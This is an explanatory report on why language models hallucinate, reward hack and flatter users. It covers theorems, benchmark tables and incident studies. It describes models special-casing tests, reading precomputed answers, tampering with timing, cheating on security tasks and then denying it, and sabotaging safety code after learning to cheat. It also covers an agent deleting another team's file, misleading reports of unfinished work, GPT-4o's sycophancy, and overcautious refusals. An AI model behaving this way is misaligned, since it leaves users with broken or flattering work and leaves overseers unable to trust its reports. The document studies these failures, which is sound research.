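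Kalai and Vempala caution that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable. After pretraining, developers post-train a model, which can reduce hallucination but make the model less calibrated. Kalai and Vempala also find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about arithmetic, or about facts that appear repeatedly, such as the titles of published articles. They mention lawyers fined $5,000 for submitting research that cited invented court cases, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. If real court cases, like articles, usually appear in several places, the theorem gives no statistical reason for a model to invent cases.

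### From recognising errors to making them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues extend this result by connecting the errors a model generates to the errors it would make in a classification test. Half the statements in the test are valid ones from the training data and half are random errors, and the task is to say which are which. Any language model can serve as the classifier if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. They then prove that

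err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is the share of the test the model gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |*V*| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration. The factor of two comes from the test being half valid statements and half errors.

A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". A calibrated model that gets 10% of the test wrong will therefore have a generation error rate of at least 0.20 − 2/364, or about 19%. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

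Some errors are not caused by missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did similarly badly, with some answers as high as 7. Language models process text in chunks that often contain several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through problems in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and found one D. So the mistake was not a limit of language models in general, even though models from three companies made it.

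Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". Their counterexample to the general claim is a system that would never hallucinate, though it would be a poor chatbot. It answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

### Each proof begins with a standard of truth

These researchers have to define an error before they can prove anything about it. Xu and colleagues count a mismatch with *f* as an error, Kalai and Vempala count any statement outside the set of facts, and Kalai and colleagues count any member of the set *E*. None of these definitions depends on whether a model could have avoided the error.

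Anyone who cites the theorems to show that hallucinations are not failures has a problem, because the theorems depend on a false statement being an error even when the model could not have avoided it. If unavoidable false statements were not errors, there would be no unavoidable errors, and a theorem proving that they exist would be false.

If a failure is inevitable, people can reasonably change what they try to do about it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes from Xu and colleagues' theorem that the goal should be to reduce and manage hallucinations rather than eliminate them. That is a claim about how to respond to hallucinations. The survey also recommends retrieving outside documents and human intervention, which would be pointless if the remaining errors did not matter.

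### The option of not answering

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post announcing the paper by Kalai and colleagues, lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception. OpenAI replies that they are not, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The post compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test made up of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
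|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The older model, o4-mini, was right slightly more often than gpt-5-thinking-mini but wrong almost three times as often. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

OpenAI's reply refutes the claim that every model must hallucinate, but abstaining removes all errors only if the model abstains whenever it is less than certain. A model that answers when it is at least 90% sure, and whose confidence is accurate, can still get up to one answer in ten wrong. It could avoid presenting a guess as fact by stating its doubt along with the answer.

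Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the guessing that remains after post-training to the way developers grade models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A model taking such a test can only gain by guessing, like a student in a multiple-choice exam, so developers who optimise for these scores end up with models that guess.

### What a wrong answer should cost

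"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a chosen level of confidence. If a model is right with probability *p*, its expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*). This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model gains by answering only if it is more than *t* sure.

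For a model that is 60% sure of its answer, the rule works out as follows:

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | Abstain |

Deducting more than about 0.04 points for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking of OpenAI's two models. Per 100 questions, o4-mini scores 24 points under ordinary grading and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22. With a one-point deduction for each wrong answer, the scores become −51 and −4.

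Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the proposal on models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% of questions to about 9%, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. A developer who adopted the method would therefore rank lower on any leaderboard that counts only right answers. When the question stated the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty tested.

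Stating the rule did not stop the models from guessing. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the checking method, so each would have done better by declining every question.

The experiment makes it harder for a developer to claim that hallucination is inevitable. The method costs more money because it calls the model three times instead of once, and it withholds some correct answers. Those may be good reasons not to use it, but they show only that the method has drawbacks, which is one of the weaker grades of "cannot".

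### Error rates in 2026

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, deducts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for declining to answer, which corresponds to *t* = 0.5. Scores run from −100 to 100. The questions test what a model can recall without search tools or supplied documents (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). When the benchmark launched in November 2025, leading models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). As of early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with 67 (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*).

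The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, which gives a fuller picture when combined with the accuracy figures. The numbers for Gemini 3 Pro Preview come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and those for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 from Artificial Analysis (2026). The two middle columns of figures and the hallucination rate for Fable 5.2 are calculated from the published numbers.

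| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | about 40% | about 6% | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | about 22% | about 13% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | about 24% | about 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (version 1.1 of the test) | 79% | about 12% | about 9% | about 57% |

Fable 5.1 was right more often than Fable 5, but greater knowledge did not by itself make it more careful. It also guessed more, and the two effects cancelled out in its score.

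Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rates in December, at 4% each. Google's earlier Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a rate of 88%. Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions between the two tests, so the comparison is not exact, but that is unlikely to account for such a large drop.

*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test of 57 models on 200 made-up species of microbe, with explicit permission to answer "NA". No model can know anything about a species that doesn't exist, so the models didn't differ in relevant knowledge, and declining was always correct. The rate of invented answers ranged from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct. Both are small models, and gpt-5-nano did slightly better than the larger gpt-5.

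All these models are computable functions, so Xu and colleagues' theorem applies equally to each and cannot explain why some hallucinate much more than others. That variation must come largely from how developers built and trained them. Developers of the worst models could therefore prevent many hallucinations with methods that other developers already use. The variation is not evidence that anyone can eliminate hallucinations while still answering hard questions.

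### Answering too little

A low hallucination rate is not always an achievement, because a model that knows very little can reach one by declining to answer almost everything. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had the third-lowest rate in December, at 8%. On an earlier version of the test, another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%, according to Artificial Analysis. Declining can also fail users, as it would if a medical chatbot declined to give the standard dose of a common painkiller.

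A model should therefore answer when it has good grounds for its answer and say when it does not. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* similarly describes the ideal as getting as many answers right as possible while keeping wrong ones to a minimum. These aims can conflict. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones.

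Hallucination is still a failure even if a useful model cannot avoid it, because it is undesirable. A developer who accepts more wrong answers in return for fewer refusals is trading one kind of failure for another, and how far to go depends on how much each harms the user. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up meaning for an acronym matters less than a made-up capacity limit for a lift.

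Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79 answers right and about 12 wrong per 100 questions. An imaginary cautious model gets 60 right and 2 wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, Fable 5.2 wins by 67 to 58. If a wrong answer loses three points, the cautious model wins by 54 to 43, and if it loses nine, by 42 to −29, assuming neither model changes its behaviour. Fable 5.2 would be the better choice for a pub quiz and the cautious model for a hospital pharmacy, although Fable 5.2 gives the same 12 wrong answers in both places.

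## Reward hacking: "the reward asked for it"

A model that gains nothing by answering "I don't know" learns to guess. Similarly, a model that gains by passing a test can learn to pass it without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* (2025) defines it as actions that do well by the literal way people judge the model (the proxy) but poorly by what they want it to do (the goal).

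People often explain such behaviour by saying that the model did what its training rewarded. They are often right about the cause. But it only follows that nothing went wrong if we add the premise of the "was not forbidden" argument, with a reward function in place of an instruction.

### How training strengthens a cheat

Suppose a developer trains a model to write programs, and one task is to count the days between two dates. Each of three tests checks the program on a different pair of dates, and the model can read the tests. The model earns a reward of 1 if its program passes all three and 0 otherwise. It could do the task honestly, with a program that calculates the number of days and accounts for leap years, or it could cheat with one that checks for the three tested pairs and returns the expected answers, which programmers call special-casing.

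At first the model special-cases in 100 of every 1,000 attempts and makes an honest attempt in the other 900. Leap years are awkward, so only 30% of the honest programs pass, while every special-cased program does. That gives 270 honest passes and 100 special-cased ones. In a simple version of training by reward, or reinforcement learning, the next round of attempts has the same mix as the attempts that just passed, so special-casing rises from 10% to 100/370, or 27%. If nothing else changes, the next rounds look like this:

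| Rounds of training | Attempts that special-case | Programs that pass the tests | Programs that work on other dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 37% | 27% |
| 1 | 27% | 49% | 22% |
| 2 | 55% | 69% | 13% |
| 3 | 80% | 86% | 6% |
| 4 | 93% | 95% | 2% |

A developer who looks only at the test scores sees steady improvement, while the programs become almost useless. Real training also improves the honest attempts, which this example leaves out. If every honest program passed, special-casing would have no advantage. If the developer hid the tests from the model, no special-cased program would pass, and the behaviour would disappear after one round.

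Anthropic has described a case in which it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a program to speed up. The model made it seven times faster, but further changes made the program fail some of its tests, so the model wrote the expected values into the code. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), Anthropic attributes such special-casing at least partly to training that had rewarded it.

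### Flawed rewards and cheating on a task

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) points out that people use the term for two different things. One is the process in the example above, in which training strengthens a behaviour because the reward function scores it more highly than the developers wanted. The other is "task gaming", in which a model cheats on a task given in a prompt, for instance by rewriting the tests.

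Special-casing often involves both a flawed reward and cheating, but either can occur without the other. A flawed reward can produce flattery without any cheating on tasks, and a model can learn to cheat without being rewarded for it. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers collected a model's solutions to programming problems under a prompt that permitted special-casing. They removed every solution that special-cased, then trained a model on the rest without that prompt. The trained model still cheated far more often than before. It had learned to cheat from something in the remaining solutions, perhaps the reasoning that led to them.

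If developers rewarded special-casing tests in training, "the reward asked for it" at least correctly explains the cause. But when a user asks a finished model for a program, there is usually no reward to earn, so someone defending the model has to argue instead that the user asked for a program that passes the tests and got one. Neither defence shows that the program does what the user needs.

### A theorem about imperfect rewards

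The "cannot be prevented" argument can also draw on a mathematical result here. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving a system by a proxy could make it worse by the true reward, which stands for what people actually want. They write *J*(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect to earn. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

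*J*_proxy(π) < *J*_proxy(π′) and *J*_true(π) > *J*_true(π′)

In other words, the two rewards rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. The paper's example is a robot whose owner wants the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen cleaned, and values each equally. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable even though it leaves out the kitchen, provided the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms.

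The result changes if the robot can act partly at random. Take one policy that cleans only the attic, and another that always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic nine times out of ten:

| Policy | Proxy (attic and bedroom) | True reward (all three rooms) |
|---|---|---|
| Attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen always, attic 90% of the time | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The policy that the owner likes less now scores higher on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the available policies include all the random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, and random policies can change those frequencies by any small amount. If neither condition holds, some small change will raise one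 reward's sum and lower the other's. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy does not avoid the problem.

The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. It also needs a continuous range of policies. For any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, Skalse and colleagues prove the opposite, that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Computers store a model's weights with limited precision, so a real model has a finite number of possible settings and this exception may well cover it. But the exception guarantees only that such a proxy exists, not that it is useful or that anyone can find it.

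The theorem also doesn't show how likely hacking is. A single pair of policies is enough to make a reward hackable, even if training would never reach either of them. For example, a reward for washing dishes is hackable relative to everything people value, because a robot that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would do badly by the reward and very well by human values. Skalse and colleagues think a robot is very unlikely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. They warn that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking" and observe that, up to 2022, developers had usually avoided reward hacking.

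They describe reward hacking as a failure from the start and do not suggest that it would be acceptable if it were unavoidable. Their definition requires a true reward that the proxy can get wrong, just as the proofs about hallucination require a standard of truth. They conclude that, to prevent reward hacking, developers should limit which policies a system can adopt, limit how hard they optimise, or use methods that do not maximise a reward. Developers should also check a trained system before releasing it.

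### Tests that only a cheat can pass

The claim that the fault lies in the specification is strongest when a test is wrong. Suppose one of the three date tests has the wrong expected answer, so that no correct program can pass. All 900 honest attempts fail, all 100 special-cased programs pass, and after a single round of training the model only special-cases.

Such mistakes are common even in careful work. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* cites two examples. Expert mathematicians had reviewed the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, but Epoch AI found errors in about a third of the official solutions. OpenAI audited part of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and found that 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests for features the problem description never mentioned. Both are used to measure models rather than train them, but if experts make this many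 mistakes in prominent tests, the much larger task sets companies buy for training probably contain many too.

*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* also suggests, more speculatively, that in many training tasks the model has nobody to report back to. An employee who cannot finish a job can tell a manager. In a training task with no simulated user, a model gets no reward for stopping and saying it is stuck, so it can earn reward only by carrying on. This resembles the grading that gives no credit for "I don't know".

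These explanations put much of the responsibility on the people who write training tasks, perhaps rightly. The engineers would call a wrong expected answer a specification fault, but the special-cased program still gives wrong answers for every other pair of dates. The developer wanted a working program, or a message saying that one of the tests looked wrong.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested whether models choose that honest option. One task required a model to complete several written assignments, but the file describing one of them was empty. The model knew that a simple program would check only that it had submitted an answer to every assignment in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and then invented a summary of an article that did not exist. When the researchers told models to skip any assignment they could not do, the rate of made-up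 answers fell below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. Similar permission worked less well in coding tasks that included one wrong test.

The same researchers found good evidence that reinforcement learning contributes to the problem. They compared four models with versions that developers had further trained to reason at length before answering. All four trained versions exploited flaws more often than the originals, by 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% on coding tasks and 43% on others. The researchers could not tell whether training had rewarded specific cheats or taught a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

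### Cheating against known wishes

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, provides evidence in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 cheated on a task even though it understood what the user wanted. METR asked o3 to write a fast program to run on a graphics chip. The program o3 wrote searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated, and returned that. It also interfered with the measurement of its running time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

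On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its cheats did match the user's intention. METR suggests that a model might treat some tasks as games in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge, especially security tasks that already call for hacking. If the intention behind a task is unclear, it may also be unclear whether exploiting a loophole counts as a failure. METR itself had trouble classifying some cases. In one task, o3 often wrote code to read answers it wrongly believed were available, and METR decided to count this as reward hacking.

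METR also tried telling o3 what it wanted. It added different sentences to one task and ran each version 20 times. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, gives the results as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Addition to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 19 |
| Do not cheat | 16 |
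| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| Researchers will use the result in work on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 14 |

With so few runs, the differences between these versions may be due to chance. But that cheating "was not forbidden" is no excuse in the 16 runs where the prompt told o3 not to cheat. METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs across one large set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set, where models could read the whole scoring function. An incentive to score well does not make cheating inevitable. People who took METR's tests could earn money for high scores, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way. However, people also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

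Forbidding cheating had more effect in a larger experiment a year later. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 security tasks with three prompts. Without a warning, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% legitimately. In the other passes they cheated, for example by looking up published solutions. The strictest prompt listed the prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and the warnings seemed to increase cheating in four. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so results for individual models are uncertain.

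The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also reported cheating in all of its capability evaluations, in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026). AISI says this matters because a model that reaches its goal by unauthorised means may cause harm in real use, and because cheating in a test may make a model appear to have an ability it lacks. All five models in AISI's security tests cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Their denials are a further failure, because no answer key required the models to deny cheating.

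### Misbehaviour that nobody rewarded

Learning to cheat can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's training where those cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that had not been rewarded.

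In one test, the researchers asked the model to help with code for a safety research project, including a tool for detecting reward hacking. The model tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow bad habit to broad misbehaviour. Rogero reports that further training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

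"The reward asked for it" does not excuse the sabotage, because training rewarded the model for passing tests and gave it nothing for damaging a safety project. The reward was still part of the cause, since the sabotage appeared when the model learned to cheat. A correct causal explanation can therefore fail as an excuse.

Researchers have not reproduced this result consistently. In 2026 AISI repeated the experiment with open models of several sizes. The models reliably learned to cheat, but wider misbehaviour appeared only in some models and some training runs, at a rate of about 4% to 12% in the clearest cases. Another team trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, which AISI had also used, on a more varied set of tasks. Both learned to cheat often, and GPT-OSS-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, but they showed essentially no misbehaviour on tests unrelated to earning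 a reward. One possible reason is that, unlike Anthropic's model, they had not first been trained on documents about reward hacking. Those documents may have led Anthropic's model to associate cheating with a malicious character. The other team's training may also have been too short, or too narrow, since almost all of the tasks involved software. However, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions a further Anthropic study, from August 2026, which found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

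It is therefore uncertain how often learned cheating leads to something worse, which developers need to know to decide how urgently to deal with it. The cheating appeared in all of these experiments, and it produces programs that don't work even if it leads to nothing worse.

### Giving a model permission to cheat

Using a technique called inoculation prompting, MacDiarmid and colleagues added a line to the training prompt telling the model that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

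Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the idea with a harmless example. They trained a model on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters, and included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English, in capitals. Because the instruction already called for Spanish, training put little pressure on the model to adopt it as a general habit. The prompt didn't call for capitals, so the model learned to use them everywhere.

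The same reasoning suggests what happens with a cheat. Take two copies of a model that write the same special-cased program for the date task and receive the same reward:

| Prompt during training | What the reward strengthens | Likely lesson for other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| "Write a program that counts the days between two dates." | Cheating against the user's wishes | The user's wishes can be ignored |
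| The same, plus "Passing the tests by any method is fine here." | Cheating with permission | Follow the prompt, even when it is unusual |

This account fits the results, but Rogero notes that researchers do not understand well why the method works. The experiment with Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b included the opposite treatment, in which the prompt called reward hacking terrible and told the model never to do it. Rewards dropped briefly, then recovered as the model resumed cheating. If cheating against instructions always taught a model that it can ignore the user's wishes, this treatment should have produced broad misbehaviour, but the researchers found almost no change on their other tests.

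The "was not forbidden" argument implies that inoculation prompting turns a cheat from a failure into a success by adding a line of permission. This is partly true, because a model that cheats with permission is not disobeying anyone, and the experiments suggest that this affects what it learns. Instructions therefore matter for attribution and for predicting what the model will do next.

But the developer still doesn't want the cheat. The special-cased program fails on other dates with or without the extra line, and the developer removes that line before releasing the model because users need programs that work. Developers give the permission as a precaution, in case they have failed to make cheating impossible. Rogero adds that the method helps developers discover which of their training tasks allow cheating. That information would be useless to anyone who thought the permission made cheating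 acceptable.

Inoculation prompting also has gaps. Jan Dubiński and colleagues showed in 2026 that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment until particular contexts bring it out. MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend combining inoculation prompting with other defences. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) explains that the method is harder to apply when companies train models on work the models did for real users, because the users' prompts did not contain the permission. A developer could insert it afterwards, but would then be training the model on actions it took in response to a different prompt, which makes the method less effective. Running the task again with the permission may be impossible if the model has already sent an email or deleted a file.

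### How much cheating developers can prevent

METR prefers to use a monitor to find loopholes in the scoring and then close them, rather than penalise a model whenever the monitor detects cheating. It warns that such penalties may teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

Recent comparisons between models show that developers can prevent a great deal of cheating. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each agent works through 25 scenarios, with repeated runs. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was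 still using, then finished without filing a report.

These are some of the results, from Gray Swan and InternetUA:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

As with hallucination, a general theorem cannot explain why one model cheats almost 80 times as often as another, and the developers of the models that cheat most could probably prevent most of it. How much cheating a developer can prevent may also change quickly. In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on one set of software tasks. Six months later, a newer OpenAI model had the lowest rate on Gray Swan's list. The two tests differ, so the comparison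 is rough.

A rate of 0.8% on ordinary tasks does not mean that OpenAI has solved the problem. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that did not cheat on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. The most serious incidents also differ from ordinary tasks. One was the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which InternetUA describes as reward hacking by OpenAI agents looking for test answers.

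### The dispute over everyday work

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in April 2026 that current models are misaligned in their everyday work, based mostly on experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On hard tasks, the models oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. Greenblatt had seen Opus 4.6 cheat in well over half of runs on some kinds of task, and other models reviewing the work often failed to point out the cheating. Greenblatt acknowledges using models unusually, often leaving them to work alone for long periods on tasks that are hard to check.

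In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running several operations at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they checked had not changed. In its report, the model described keeping the old versions as an "additive approach" for the sake of "backward compatibility". When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

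Such cases may show the limits of the models' ability rather than misalignment. The task may have been too hard, or the model may have lost track of what it had done. Greenblatt concedes that for many of the examples it is unclear how much of the problem is alignment and how much is capability. Inability could easily explain the unfinished conversion. It explains the misleading report less well, because the model gave the right answer as soon as someone asked, though a model may be able to answer a direct question without being able to notice the problem unprompted.

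Whichever explanation is right, the user received a report that made unfinished work look finished, which is a failure by the user's standard. The disagreement about ability is over what caused the failure, and partly over the meaning of "misaligned", which some writers reserve for behaviour that does not come from confusion or incompetence.

In the comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an employee of an AI company gave a different defence of the view that current models are "pretty aligned". The employee compared them with what many researchers had feared from models this capable, such as secretly working against their training or seeking power across many situations. The employee thought current models did not do these things and that their misleading reports came from simple learned habits rather than strategy. Greenblatt agreed with much of this. The employee accepted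 that the misbehaviour was more common than they had thought, and denied that it was "not a big deal". Neither took the absence of scheming to mean that nothing had gone wrong.

They do have reason to care about the cause, because it affects what developers should do. If the models merely lack ability, more capable ones should produce better work and more accurate reports without special effort. Greenblatt thinks the main cause is training that rewards work for looking good when it is hard to check. If so, more capable models might write misleading reports that are more convincing. Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that these particular problems would be greatly reduced within a year, but expected similar ones to persist on tasks where even human experts disagree about what counts as good work.

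## Sycophancy: "users prefer it"

A model that learns from users' approval can earn a high reward by pleasing people, whether or not its answers are right. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. People who excuse this behaviour tend to confuse the claim that users want agreement with the claim that training on approval, or competition for customers, makes flattery unavoidable. The first is about whether flattery is desirable, and the second is about whether it can be prevented.

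Only the first claim could excuse the behaviour, because if agreement really serves users best, a model that agrees with them has not failed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model praised almost anything. In the newsletter jasmi.news, Jasmine Sun describes users getting cheerful replies when they tested it with deliberately terrible business ideas or asked whether it was fine that they had stopped their medication and believed they were Jesus. *Artificial Sweeteners* (Winecoff, 2025) reports that some users said the model had encouraged them to stop taking medication or to lash out at strangers.

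OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* admits that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training in more detail. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including ones for whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to the model's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

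Before release, automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the experts who test each model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nothing in its release process measured it. The company put the users' approval ahead of the experts' unease, and later called that "the wrong call".

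By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. So the update failed by OpenAI's own written standard, even though the users who tried it approved. OpenAI could also have prevented this increase in sycophancy, because it had a less flattering version to go back to.

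Users disagreed about the flattery. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, complained about "absurd, unearned praise" and called it manipulation. Other users grew attached to GPT-4o, and many of them protested when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. The company soon restored access for paying customers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) mentions this backlash from users who had come to depend on the model.

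The protests show that some people wanted GPT-4o, but they are weaker evidence that those people wanted flattery. The protesters had lost a familiar conversational style, and the version they missed was not the April update. Still, some of them may well have missed being praised. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that scored overt praise in long conversations. In the ChatGPT app, the average intensity of praise was 1.66 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5.

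### Experiments on flattering advice

The best-known evidence that users prefer sycophancy is also evidence that it harms them. It comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, October 2025), which reported two experiments. The figures below come from the version that *Science* published in March 2026 (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which added a third experiment.

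The researchers first compared 11 models with people who had answered the same kinds of question. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to be a gap in percentage points rather than a ratio, because the human rate was zero for one set of questions. That set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, and it included only posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. The Decoder quotes an exchange about someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

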